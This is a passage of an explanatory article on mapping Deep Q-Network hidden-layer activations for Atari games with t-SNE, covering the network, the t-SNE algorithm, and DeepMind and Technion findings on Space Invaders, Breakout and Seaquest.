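# Mapping the hidden states of Deep Q-Networks with t-SNE and semi-aggregated MDPs

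## Deep Q-Networks and the hidden layer that gets mapped

A Deep Q-Network (DQN) is a neural network that takes recent frames of a video game and predicts the future reward for each action the player can take. A program that always picks the action with the highest prediction can play many Atari games well, but reading the network's weights does not show how. Researchers can instead record the numbers in the network's last hidden layer during play. The algorithm t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close, then turns them into a map with one point per recorded game state. Researchers at DeepMind published such a map in 2015. In 2016 and 2017, a group at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, divided maps of three Atari games into clusters. They used the clusters to build a small model of the agent's behaviour, called a semi-aggregated Markov decision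 process (SAMDP). How much these maps and models reveal about the network's choice of actions depends on what the network computes, how DeepMind trained it and what the researchers recorded.

### The papers

Pictures of decision processes are older than deep learning. In *Learning Embedded Maps of Markov Processes*, Engel and Mannor (2001) presented HEMP, an algorithm that learns a map of such a process, and drew the result in two dimensions. HEMP uses the probabilities of moving from one state to another, whereas the DQN maps use distances between a network's activations, so two states can be neighbours on a DQN map even if play never leads from one to the other.

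DeepMind researchers published a first version of DQN in 2013 and the standard one in *Nature* in February 2015. For the 2015 paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 49 Atari games, with the same architecture and settings. The agent reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of the games. The paper also included a t-SNE map of the last hidden layer for Space Invaders.

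The Technion work began with *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor, 2016), which sorted the states on its maps into clusters by hand and was presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2016. Two more papers from the group date from the same month. Both replaced the manual sorting with clustering algorithms and fitted a SAMDP to the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) called the earlier method, which Zahavy and Mannor had helped devise, tedious and noted that no quantitative evidence backed its claim to have found skills. *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) was a short workshop paper presented as work in progress. In April 2017 the group merged all three papers under the title of the first, and this merged version (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor) is the fullest account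 of the procedure. The papers share authors, games and most of their method, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

DQN is now a historical system. By 2020 a later agent had succeeded at 57 Atari games, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Atari is still a hard test, at least for agents trained on less experience. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) compared several agents after 200 million frames on ten especially hard games. Its agent, Wayfarer, matched the strong DreamerV3, but human players did at least as well as every agent in five of the games, and in Pitfall! no agent achieved a positive return. The Atari experiments in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still use DQN's three convolutional layers and 512-unit hidden layer, with a different output on top.

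### States, actions and Q-values

DQN belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Researchers in this field usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each transition from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In an Atari game, the actions are joystick movements and the fire button, and the reward is the change in score.

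The agent's goal is to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Mnih and colleagues set it to 0.99 for every game. A reward 69 decisions away therefore counts half as much as an immediate one. The agent makes 15 decisions per second of play, so 69 decisions take less than five seconds. A reward one minute away counts roughly one ten-thousandth as much as an immediate one.

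The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy, Q-values obey the Bellman equation, which ties each state to the next:

Q*(s,a) = E[ r + γ·max_a′ Q*(s′,a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and E is the average over any randomness in the game. DQN approximates Q*. From here on, "Q-value" means the network's prediction, and the "value" of a state means the highest Q-value of any action in that state. The maps most often use colour to show value.

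A rally in Pong shows how the value of a state differs from the Q-values of its actions. Mnih and colleagues tracked a trained network's predictions as the ball moved towards the agent's paddle. While the ball was still some way off, every action had a Q-value of about 0.7, so the choice hardly mattered. A little later the Q-value of "up" was still high, but that of "down" had dropped to −0.9, because moving down would have lost the ball and the point. The value of the state is its highest Q-value, so it stayed high throughout. The two moments would look much alike on a map coloured by value, although the agent's choice of action matters only in the second.

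### From pixels to a choice of action

An Atari frame is 210 by 160 pixels in up to 128 colours. The preprocessing takes the brighter of two successive frames at each pixel, since some objects appear only in every other frame, then converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84. The input is a stack of four such frames, because a single frame could not show which way a ball is moving. The stack only approximates the true state of the game, which is stored in the emulator's memory and is not accessible to the agent. Each point on a map represents one of these stacks, and the Markov condition holds for them only approximately.

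Mnih and colleagues give the layers as follows:

| Layer | What it does | Numbers it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Input | four stacked frames | 84 × 84 × 4 |
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters of 8 × 8, moving 4 pixels at a time | 20 × 20 × 32 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters of 4 × 4, moving 2 at a time | 9 × 9 × 64 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters of 3 × 3, moving 1 at a time | 7 × 7 × 64 |
| Last hidden layer | 512 units, each connected to all of the above | 512 |
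| Output | one linear unit per action | 4 to 18 |

A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture and notes where each one matches. Every hidden layer also applies a rectifier, which replaces negative results with zero. The 512 numbers that come out of the last hidden layer are the activations, written h(s) for a state s. Only one step of arithmetic separates them from the Q-values:

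Q(s,a) = w_a · h(s) + b_a

For each action a, the network has a list of 512 weights, w_a, and a constant, b_a. It multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the products and adds the constant. The agent takes the action with the largest total.

Several things follow from this formula. Whatever the network has extracted from the screen can affect the choice of action only through h(s), so two states with identical activations get identical Q-values and the same preferred action. States with similar activations get similar Q-values, because the difference has a ceiling:

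|Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a)| ≤ ‖w_a‖ · ‖h(s) − h(s′)‖

States with similar Q-values need not have similar activations. The agent's preference for action a over action a′ depends on (w_a − w_a′) · h(s) plus a constant, and even with 18 actions, at most 17 of these differences are independent. Because the activations have 512 dimensions, two states can lie far apart along the other 495 or more and still produce the same ranking of actions. When two Q-values are nearly tied, a tiny change in the activations can also change which action the agent chooses. Nearby activations are therefore a fair sign of similar Q-values, but the distance between activations is a poor guide to whether the agent's decisions differ.

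This layer is still worth mapping because it is the last one before the output layer reduces the network's representation to a handful of Q-values. Baram and colleagues treat its activations as the agent's learned representation of the game state. Raw pixels would be a worse starting point. In Seaquest, a submarine game, a few pixels show whether the player has picked up a diver, and Zahavy and colleagues point out in the merged paper that these pixels determine whether surfacing refills the oxygen or loses a life. Two screens with nearly identical pixels can therefore call for opposite actions, and a network that plays well has to represent them differently somewhere before its output.

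### Training choices that affect the maps

During training the agent stores its experience in a replay memory that holds the most recent million frames. The learning algorithm draws random batches of 32 steps from it, which breaks up the strong resemblance between one moment of play and the next. For each step it computes a target:

- y = r, if the episode ends there;
- y = r + γ·max_a′ Q_target(s′,a′), otherwise.

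It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between Q(s,a) and y. Q_target is an older copy of the network, refreshed at fixed intervals so the target does not shift with every update. Mnih and colleagues trained each network on 50 million frames, about 38 days of play.

The target consists largely of the network's own earlier predictions, so a value on a map is an estimate that may be wrong, not a record of the reward the agent went on to collect. The objective also has no term for grouping states or representing phases of play, so any such groups on the maps are a by-product of learning to predict reward.

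Reward clipping is one detail of the set-up that matters for reading the maps. Because scores differ enormously between games, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. They acknowledged that this could hurt performance, since the agent can no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. In Seaquest, an enemy is worth 20 points at the start and a rescued diver can be worth up to 1,000 later on, but each counts as 1 in training, so Q-values measure discounted scoring events rather than points.

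DQN also handles the beginnings and ends of episodes differently. At the start of a game, it has fewer than four frames to stack, so it fills the gaps with frames of zeros, an input that never recurs later in play. At the end of an episode, the target has no future term. This case is common in games with a life counter, because Mnih and colleagues treated each lost life as the end of an episode during training.

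Finally, the agent follows an ε-greedy policy, taking a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. In training, ε fell from 1.0 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed there; for evaluation it was 0.05. Baram and colleagues also allowed 5% random actions while recording their data. At that rate, the chance of at least one random draw in 14 decisions, about one second of play, is slightly above one half. Some of the movement between regions of a map therefore comes from this added randomness.

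### Options, and the data behind a map

The Technion group looked for groups of similar states and also for courses of action that last many steps, which reinforcement learning calls options. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced the term in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* to extend the ordinary notion of an action. An option has three parts: a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives the probability of ending in each state. Lintunen and Machado give the example of descending a ladder. An ordinary action counts as an option that lasts a single step.

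DQN has no built-in options. It chooses each action separately and keeps no plan from one to the next. The options reported in the Technion papers are stretches of play in which the agent only appears to be following an option. Play enters a region of the map, stays there for a while and leaves by a particular exit. Detecting this pattern requires the order in which the agent visited the states, not just their activations.

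For each game the group let a trained agent play and recorded 120,000 game states. Across the papers, the record for each state includes:

- the 512 activations of the last hidden layer;
- the Q-values of all actions;
- the game frame;
- the state's place in the order of visits.

For the manual analysis, Zahavy and colleagues also kept the reward, the action played, an end-of-episode signal, and gradients that measure how strongly each input pixel affects the prediction. They extracted game-specific features from the frames, such as the player's position and the number of lives left.

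If each recorded state corresponds to one decision, 120,000 states cover about two and a quarter hours of play. DeepMind's Space Invaders map covers two hours. All of these states come from the agent's own play, except in a second DeepMind map, which also includes half an hour of human play. If the agent never reaches a part of the game, the map has no points for it and doesn't show what the network would do there.

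Only the activations go into t-SNE, as a table of 120,000 rows and 512 columns. The researchers use the Q-values, frames and order of visits afterwards to colour the points, look up what was on the screen and trace the agent's path from one region to another.

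## How t-SNE turns activations into a two-dimensional map

t-SNE gives every row in the table of activations a position on a plane, but it has no formula for converting 512 numbers into two. Instead it scatters the points at random in a small clump and moves them step by step until states with similar activations lie close together. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, developed it from an older method, Stochastic Neighbor Embedding (SNE), which Hinton and Sam Roweis had published in 2002. Because there is no conversion formula, a finished map has no place for a game state recorded later. Researchers who want to add one have to run the algorithm again or extend it.

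t-SNE works less well on data that vary in very many ways at once. For such data, van der Maaten and Hinton suggested running it on the output of a deep network, for example an autoencoder, which learns to compress its input and reproduce it. The DQN maps follow a similar plan, except that DQN learns to predict reward, so its last hidden layer need not preserve everything on the screen.

### Neighbour probabilities among the activations

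Let x_i be the activations of state i, and ‖x_i − x_j‖ the straight-line distance between the activations of states i and j. For each state i, t-SNE turns its distances to all other states into probabilities:

p_(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_(k≠i) exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

The top of the fraction is the affinity of state j to state i, which follows a Gaussian, or bell curve, of width σ_i centred on state i. The bottom sums the affinities to state i over every state k other than i, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A state is never its own neighbour, so p_(i|i) is 0.

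Suppose a state has only two neighbours, at distances 1 and 3, and the width is 1. Their affinities are exp(−1/2) and exp(−9/2), a ratio of e^4, or about 54.6 to 1. The nearer neighbour gets 98.2% of the probability and the farther one 1.8%. Increasing the width extends the state's neighbourhood. With a width of 3, the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1 and the split becomes 61% to 39%.

Researchers do not choose the widths themselves. They choose one number for the whole map, the perplexity:

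Perp(P_i) = 2^H(P_i), where H(P_i) = −Σ_j p_(j|i) · log₂ p_(j|i)

P_i is the full set of probabilities around state i, and H is its entropy in bits, which measures how widely the probability spreads. If k neighbours have equal shares, the perplexity is k, so it works as a smooth count of neighbours. In the example, the perplexity is 1.09 at width 1 and 1.95 at width 3. For each state, t-SNE searches for the σ_i that produces the chosen perplexity, which makes the curves narrower in crowded regions of the data than in sparse ones.

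Van der Maaten and Hinton put typical perplexities between 5 and 50, and *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) still gives that range. According to the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), practitioners lack clear guidance on how to use the existing methods. The Technion group used a perplexity of 30, so each neighbourhood contains about 30 of the 120,000 states, or one four-thousandth of the data. At 15 decisions per second, 30 consecutive states span two seconds of play. Successive inputs to the network share three of their four frames, so much of a state's neighbourhood may consist of the moments just before and after it.

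The probabilities are not yet symmetric. For an isolated state i, the nearest neighbour j can have a high p_(j|i) while p_(i|j) is almost zero, because j has many closer neighbours of its own. t-SNE combines the two directions:

p_ij = (p_(j|i) + p_(i|j)) / 2n

Here n is the number of states, and all the p_ij together add up to 1. The values for any one state add up to more than 1/(2n), so even an outlier's position has some effect on the fit. Without that minimum, an outlier could land almost anywhere on the map.

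These formulas depend only on differences between squared distances. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels out. Neighbours at distances of about 4.1 and 5 therefore get the same 54.6 to 1 ratio as neighbours at 1 and 3, although the farther neighbour is only about 1.2 times as far away in the first pair and three times as far in the second. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that a map can't show how strongly its clusters separate in the original data.

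### Similarities on the plane and the crowding problem

A plane has too little room to reproduce the distances between high-dimensional points. In ten dimensions, doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by 1,024, whereas doubling a disc's radius multiplies its area by only 4. Eleven points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can on a plane. Once a point's close neighbours are placed on the map, there isn't enough area left for the points at moderate distances. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem.

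SNE also used Gaussian curves on the plane. To keep small distances accurate, it had to place moderately distant points too far apart, which created a weak pull between each such pair. There were so many of these pairs that their combined pull squeezed the points towards the centre and closed the gaps between clusters.

t-SNE replaces the Gaussian on the plane with a Student-t curve with one degree of freedom, which falls off much more slowly. If y_i is the position of state i on the map, the similarity of two map points is:

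q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)^(−1) / Σ_(k≠l) (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)^(−1)

The denominator sums over all pairs of different points, so the q_ij also add up to 1. At large distances, the numerator falls off roughly as the inverse square of the distance, much more slowly than the Gaussian.

The neighbours at distances 1 and 3 show what the slower decline does. To match their ratio of 54.6 to 1 on the plane, the farther neighbour needs a value of 1 + d² that is 54.6 times the nearer one's, where d is the distance on the plane. If the nearer neighbour sits at distance 1, its value is 2. The farther one then needs 1 + d² = 109.2, which puts it at a distance of about 10.4. A Gaussian of width 1 on the plane would have put it at 3. The same calculation for other distances, with the nearer neighbour always at distance 1 in both spaces, gives:

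| Farther neighbour's distance in the data | Ratio of affinities | Its distance on the plane |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.25 to 1 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 4.5 to 1 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 54.6 to 1 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 1,808 to 1 | 60 |

The example ignores all other points and the symmetrisation, so pairs on a real map will not land at exactly these distances, but it does show why gaps widen. Close neighbours keep nearly their original spacing, while a moderate distance between activations becomes a large one on the map. This stretching leaves more room for small distances and removes most of the unwanted pull towards the centre. Ben Zrihem and colleagues attribute the well-separated clusters on their DQN maps to this remedy for crowding. The width of an empty strip between two clusters therefore depends on both the Student-t curve and the network.

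### Moving the points

t-SNE now has a target similarity p_ij for every pair of states and a current similarity q_ij for the same pair on the map. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

C = Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) p_ij · log(p_ij / q_ij)

The algorithm tries to minimise C, which is zero only if every q_ij equals its p_ij. C penalises placing similar states far apart more heavily than placing dissimilar states close together. Suppose a pair has a target of 0.01 but a map similarity of only 0.0001, so two similar states have ended up far apart. With natural logarithms, this pair adds 0.046 to C. If the two values are swapped, two dissimilar states sit close together, and the pair's own term is slightly negative, at −0.0005. This mistake raises C only indirectly, because the q_ij must add up to 1 and a high similarity for the wrong pair leaves less for pairs of similar states.

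To reduce C, t-SNE computes its gradient, the direction in which moving a point would increase C fastest:

∂C/∂y_i = 4 Σ_(j≠i) (p_ij − q_ij) · (y_i − y_j) / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)

The algorithm moves the point the opposite way. If p_ij is larger than q_ij, the two points are too far apart for their target, and point i moves towards point j. If p_ij is smaller, point i moves away. Each point responds to the sum of these pulls and pushes from all the others. One step, from time t−1 to time t, is:

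y_i(t) = y_i(t−1) − η · ∂C/∂y_i + α(t) · (y_i(t−1) − y_i(t−2))

The learning rate η sets the step size. The last term, momentum, adds a fraction α(t) of the previous move, which speeds up progress in a steady direction. Van der Maaten and Hinton print a plus sign in front of the gradient, but gradient descent requires a minus sign. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) writes it with the minus sign.

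t-SNE draws the starting positions from a Gaussian with a variance of 0.0001, so the points begin about a hundredth of a unit from the center of the map. For the first steps, it multiplies all the p_ij by a constant, which is called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for 50 steps. In *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms*, Van der Maaten (2014) raised it to 12 for 250 steps, having found that early exaggeration matters more for larger data sets. The q_ij still add up to 1, so almost all of them are much too small to match the enlarged p_ij, and attraction dominates. Similar points contract into tight clusters with empty space between them, and these clusters can move past one another before the map settles.

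Linderman and Steinerberger proved that, with suitable settings, well-separated clusters contract exponentially fast during early exaggeration. In their test on 10,000 handwritten digits, using settings they chose, this phase did nearly all the grouping, and the later steps mostly rearranged the groups. With the usual exaggeration factor of 12 and a step size of 200, the guarantee holds up to roughly 20,000 points, about a sixth of the number in a Technion map. Beyond that limit, the contraction slows.

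The objective also has many local minima, arrangements that no small move can improve. The random start affects which one the algorithm reaches, so two runs on the same activations can produce different maps. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality of the maps varied little from run to run in their experiments, but the clusters may still end up in different places.

### The Technion settings

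Zahavy and colleagues reduced the 512 activations to 50 numbers per state with principal component analysis (PCA) before running t-SNE, and used a fast approximation of the algorithm called Barnes-Hut. They gave the size of the data as the reason. The first preprint, from February 2016, also lists a perplexity of 30 and 3,000 iterations, which the conference version leaves out of its methods section. The set-up resembles the standard experiments in the t-SNE literature:

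| Source | Points | Dimensions after PCA | Perplexity | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Maaten and Hinton | 6,000 digits | 30 | 40 | 1,000 |
| van der Maaten | 70,000 digits | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 120,000 game states | 50 | 30 | 3,000 |

PCA finds the direction in the 512-dimensional space along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Keeping only a state's coordinates along the first 50 directions preserves as much of the variation as any 50 directions can. Each distance calculation then involves 50 differences instead of 512.

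Van der Maaten and Hinton's original t-SNE paper used PCA to reduce the data to 30 dimensions in all of its experiments, because this sped up the distance calculations and suppressed some noise without severely distorting the distances. A reviewer for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) nevertheless called the PCA step strange, since t-SNE already reduces the number of dimensions, and wrongly said that the original paper had definitely not used PCA first. Van der Maaten also used PCA before t-SNE with 50 dimensions. One of the data sets he reduced this way is quite close to the DQN case, with 1,024 activations per image from the last convolutional layer of a network trained to classify small photographs. After PCA and t-SNE, a classifier that used only positions on the map had an error of about 25%, not much worse than a standard linear classifier that used all 1,024 activations.

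That precedent supports the general practice but does not show that 50 dimensions are enough for DQN. PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, regardless of how much each direction affects the Q-values. So it may have discarded a low-variance direction that determines which of two nearly tied actions has the higher Q-value.

The Barnes-Hut approximation makes t-SNE practical for large numbers of states. Exact t-SNE compares every point with every other, and van der Maaten and Hinton considered it infeasible beyond about 10,000 points. With 120,000 states, there are 14.4 billion ordered pairs, and storing an 8-byte number for each would take about 115 gigabytes. Exact t-SNE would also have to recompute the similarities on the map at every iteration.

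Van der Maaten reduced the computation in two places. When computing the target probabilities, the program keeps p_(j|i) only for each point's nearest neighbours and sets the rest to zero. The number of neighbours is three times the perplexity, so a perplexity of 30 gives 90 neighbours per state and 10.8 million probabilities in total. This loses little accuracy because the Gaussian already makes the other probabilities almost zero. A search tree finds the neighbours without comparing every pair of points.

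The pushes between map points are harder to shorten, because every point repels every other. Here the program borrows a method that astronomers use to simulate galaxies. It divides the map into four squares, divides each of those into four, and continues until no square holds more than one point. For each square it stores the number of points and their average position. When it computes the push on a point, it treats all the points in a distant square as one heavy point at that average position, provided that:

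r / d < θ

Here r is the diagonal of the square and d is the distance from the point to the average position of the points in the square. With θ = 0.5, a square with a diagonal of 2 qualifies if that distance is more than 4. With θ = 0, the program computes every push exactly, and the work per iteration grows in proportion to n². The approximation reduces this to n log n. At θ = 0.5, van der Maaten mapped 70,000 digits on a laptop in 751 seconds, which would have taken the original algorithm many days. On samples small enough for both versions to run, the difference in quality was negligible. Later programs are faster still. *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* replaces the tree of squares with interpolation based on the fast Fourier transform, and finds neighbours approximately.

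Zahavy and colleagues also made three-dimensional maps, on which they drew arrows for the agent's moves from state to state. The formulas stay the same, except that each y_i has three coordinates and the program divides space into cubes. Another ICML reviewer asked what the third dimension added and complained that clusters could no longer be compared between the two-dimensional and three-dimensional maps. The comparison is difficult because t-SNE optimises each map separately, so the only sure way to match clusters is to check which game states they contain.

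### What the objective rewards and what it leaves free

The objective favours maps that keep each state's nearest neighbours close to it. Van der Maaten and Hinton checked this on 6,000 labelled images of handwritten digits by guessing each digit's label from its nearest neighbour. The error was 5.75% when they measured nearness with all 784 pixels and 5.13% when they used the two coordinates of a map made with a variant of t-SNE. Game states have no such labels, so the DQN maps cannot be checked this way.

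The axes of a map have no meaning. Only distances between map points enter the formula for q_ij, so rotating, shifting or mirroring the map does not change C. Being at the top of a Breakout map therefore doesn't make a cluster similar to one at the top of a Seaquest map. The scale is not fixed in advance either. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) derives a scale that grows without bound as the number of points increases and the neighbourhoods shrink, so a distance of 10 can mean different things on a small map and a large one.

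The size of a cluster is a poor guide to how varied its states are, because t-SNE adjusts the width σ_i to the local density. If all the distances within an isolated group of states were ten times larger, the perplexity search would make the widths ten times larger too, and the probabilities within the group would stay the same. A group of almost identical screens and a group of very different ones can therefore cover similar areas on the map.

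Distances between clusters are only loosely constrained. When two clusters share no neighbours, every p_ij between them is zero, so they repel each other weakly and the objective sets no target distance between them. Clusters linked by some shared neighbours do attract each other, so the overall layout isn't pure chance, and van der Maaten and Hinton list the ability to reveal some large-scale structure among t-SNE's strengths. Theory offers little guidance on how much of that layout to believe. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (2026) describes it as an open problem to prove what the best maps converge to as data accumulate at realistic perplexities. Two maps of the same game could arrange the same groups of states quite differently and fit the activations almost equally well. This matters for the DQN maps because the Technion group later used the map coordinates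 to define the clusters of its SAMDPs.

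## What the maps of Atari games showed

### DeepMind's Space Invaders maps

In Space Invaders, the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens, with a few orange bunkers for cover. Destroying the last alien brings up a new screen full of aliens. Mnih and colleagues let their trained network play for two hours at 15 decisions per second, or about 108,000 states. They coloured the points of the resulting map by value, from dark blue (lowest) to dark red (highest), and printed screenshots for some of them.

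Full screens have high values, partly cleared screens have lower ones because less reward is within reach, and nearly cleared screens have high values again. Mnih and colleagues explain the second rise by saying that the network has learned that finishing a screen leads to a new one full of aliens. The discount factor of 0.99 makes this plausible. If a new screen is two seconds away, its first rewards are 30 decisions off and still count for 0.99^30, or about 74%, of an immediate reward. A network that counted only the aliens in view would have given nearly cleared screens the lowest values.

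Most neighbouring points on the map are screens that look alike. Mnih and colleagues were more interested in the exceptions, where screens that looked different but had similar expected rewards landed close together. They suggest that the bunkers matter little near the end of a level, so screens with different bunkers can produce similar activations. This fits the idea that the last hidden layer represents what affects future reward and drops some visual details that don't. However, the evidence is a few selected screenshots, which cannot show how common such pairs are.

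Another map combined the two hours of agent play, in blue, with 30 minutes of human play, in orange. The two sets of points had a similar structure and overlapped in many places. Mnih and colleagues inferred that the network's representation generalises to states produced by a policy other than its own, and that the agent follows sequences of states similar to those in human play.

The overlap only partly supports the claim about generalisation. The aliens march in formation whoever is playing, so many of the human's screens would resemble the agent's even in raw pixels. A map of the raw pixels would help to show how much of the overlap comes from the network and how much from the game. Similar activations also guarantee only similar predictions, which could be wrong for both players. The claim about sequences needs further evidence, because the map does not show the order in which either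 player reached the states.

### The Technion's manual method

DeepMind used its two maps to illustrate a paper about performance, while the Technion group made such maps its main subject and built a program for exploring them. The map is on the left of the program's window. On the right, the researcher chooses what the colours stand for, such as value or the time at which the agent reached each state. Clicking a point shows its game frame and a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the predicted value. Two buttons step backwards and forwards through the game from that frame.

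Zahavy and colleagues used the features they had extracted from the frames to colour the points or to show only a chosen subset, such as the Seaquest states in which the submarine is near the surface.

| Game | Features extracted from the frames |
|---|---|
| Breakout | paddle position, ball position and direction, missing bricks, whether a tunnel exists |
| Seaquest | submarine position, rising or diving, oxygen, enemies, divers in the water, divers on board, lives |
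| Pacman | player position and direction, bricks left, distance to the nearest ghost, lives, whether the ghosts are vulnerable, whether the bonus box is visible |

Some of these features are approximations. In Breakout, for instance, the program records a tunnel when at least one column of bricks is clear. The choice of features also limits what a researcher is likely to notice, since the map can only be coloured by features that someone has programmed.

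The arrows on the three-dimensional maps helped the researchers find options. For each region with a clear entrance and exit, they tried to describe in words when the option starts and stops. If all the arrows left the region through the same place, they called the option a landmark option.

The ICML reviewers disagreed about how much this method contributes. One found the results convincing and thought the tool could be faster than watching many replays, but objected that the process was still largely manual, since someone has to define the features, look through the screenshots and work out what each cluster means. The reviewer also pointed out that related states can be spread over several clusters, whose boundaries are not always obvious. This is visible in the published figures, where the label for refuelling before an episode appears in four separate places on the Seaquest map, and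 the label for the bonus box appears in three on the Pacman map. Zahavy and colleagues do not report checking whether a second person would draw the same boundaries.

Another reviewer asked how the analysis differed from DeepMind's. The clearest differences are the hand-made features and the arrows, which let the group make claims about how play unfolds as well as about individual screens. A third reviewer could not tell which colours meant high values, and the conference version explains that red is high and blue is low.

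### Breakout

In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points, and the player loses a turn if the ball reaches the bottom of the screen. The game has two screens of bricks, worth 448 points each. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball can bounce around above the bricks, scoring repeatedly while the paddle is in no danger of missing it. Discounting makes this strategy even more attractive, because the rewards come in quick succession.

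Zahavy and colleagues divided the map into nine numbered groups:

| Cluster | What the screens have in common |
|---|---|
| 1 | no tunnel yet, ball heading towards the place where the agent is digging |
| 2 | no tunnel yet, ball on the right side |
| 3 | no tunnel yet, ball bouncing back from the bricks in the tunnel |
| 4 and 6 | tunnel open, ball above the bricks |
| 5 | tunnel open, ball below the bricks |
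| 7 | ball above the bricks although the tunnel is incomplete |
| 8 | end of an episode |
| 9 | start of an episode |

The researchers concluded that the Breakout agent had learned a two-stage policy of first digging a tunnel on the left and then keeping the ball above the bricks for as long as possible. In clusters 1 to 3, value rises as the bricks in the tunnel disappear, and it peaks when the tunnel opens. Once the agent enters these clusters, it stays there until the tunnel is finished. All the arrows from clusters 1–3 to clusters 4–7 pass through a single point on the three-dimensional map, so the researchers classed the digging stage as a landmark option.

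DeepMind's network for the same game showed a similar rise in value. Mnih and colleagues found that its value was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, about 21 just before the ball broke through to the top, and more than 23 afterwards. Since each brick counts as 1 in training, these values are discounted counts of bricks. The two groups trained their networks separately, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two Technion papers. It supports the interpretation of the values but not the division into clusters.

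The one-way passage from digging to scoring is weaker evidence for an option than it looks. Bricks do not grow back during a screen, so any player that opens a tunnel, even by hitting bricks at random, cannot return to a state without one. The preference for the left side is more informative about the policy, because the rules allow a tunnel anywhere.

A later experiment also suggests that what a network learns about tunnels can depend on where they are. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) trained an agent with a different algorithm, A2C, on a version of Breakout whose game state they could edit. The agent's saliency maps highlighted the tunnel, which could mean that it had learned to aim at tunnels. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting did not simply follow the tunnel; it grew weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger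 when they moved right. Mirroring the whole scene did not preserve the pattern either. They measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so the experiment does not show whether the agent would have aimed at the displaced tunnel.

Cluster 7 comes from a bug in the emulator, which sometimes lets the ball through the wall before the tunnel is complete. The network gave these states high values, as it did other states with the ball above the wall. Zahavy and colleagues took the separate cluster as a sign that the representation depends on the game's dynamics as well as on pixels. The high values suggest that the network predicts what a ball above the bricks will do, even when the tunnel is unfinished. But the separation itself has a simpler explanation, which is that an unbroken wall looks different from one with a hole in it.

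Colouring the map by time showed that, with only a few bricks left, the agent kept returning to the same states while the ball followed a fixed path that hit no bricks. Zahavy and colleagues describe the agent as stuck in a local optimum. This finding depends less on t-SNE than the others do, since anyone can confirm it by watching the frames in order.

### Seaquest

In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers before the oxygen runs out. Surfacing with six divers earns a bonus and raises the points for later enemies and divers. Surfacing with one to five divers only refills the oxygen, and surfacing with none loses a life. Zahavy and colleagues report that DQN scored about 5,000, compared with about 100,000 for human experts.

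The map separates states mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine has a diver on board. Other clusters have more to do with what the game draws on the screen. In two of them, the oxygen bar flickers because the supply is low. Three more correspond to stages of losing a life: the submarine appears in black and white, then drops replace it, then it disappears. These last three probably don't represent different strategies, since the life is already lost. A cluster can therefore reflect a difference in appearance that matters little to the choice of action.

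The agent's value estimates partly explain its weakness. They rose and fell with the remaining oxygen and the number of enemies, but divers, whether in the water or on board, did not raise them. The agent spent its time shooting enemies. It never visited the lowest third of the screen or carried more than two divers, so the recorded play never includes the six-diver bonus. It had learned not to surface completely without a diver on board, so as its oxygen fell it moved up and kept shooting just below the surface.

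With a diver on board, the agent moved to another part of the map, where Zahavy and colleagues identified a refuelling option. It works as follows:

1. The agent picks up a diver and enters the region at one of two places, depending on how much oxygen is left.
2. It carries on shooting enemies while the oxygen runs down.
3. At a critical oxygen level, it heads for the surface.
4. It passes through a single exit cluster to the refuelling cluster, where oxygen rises quickly. On a map coloured by oxygen, this cluster looks like a rainbow.

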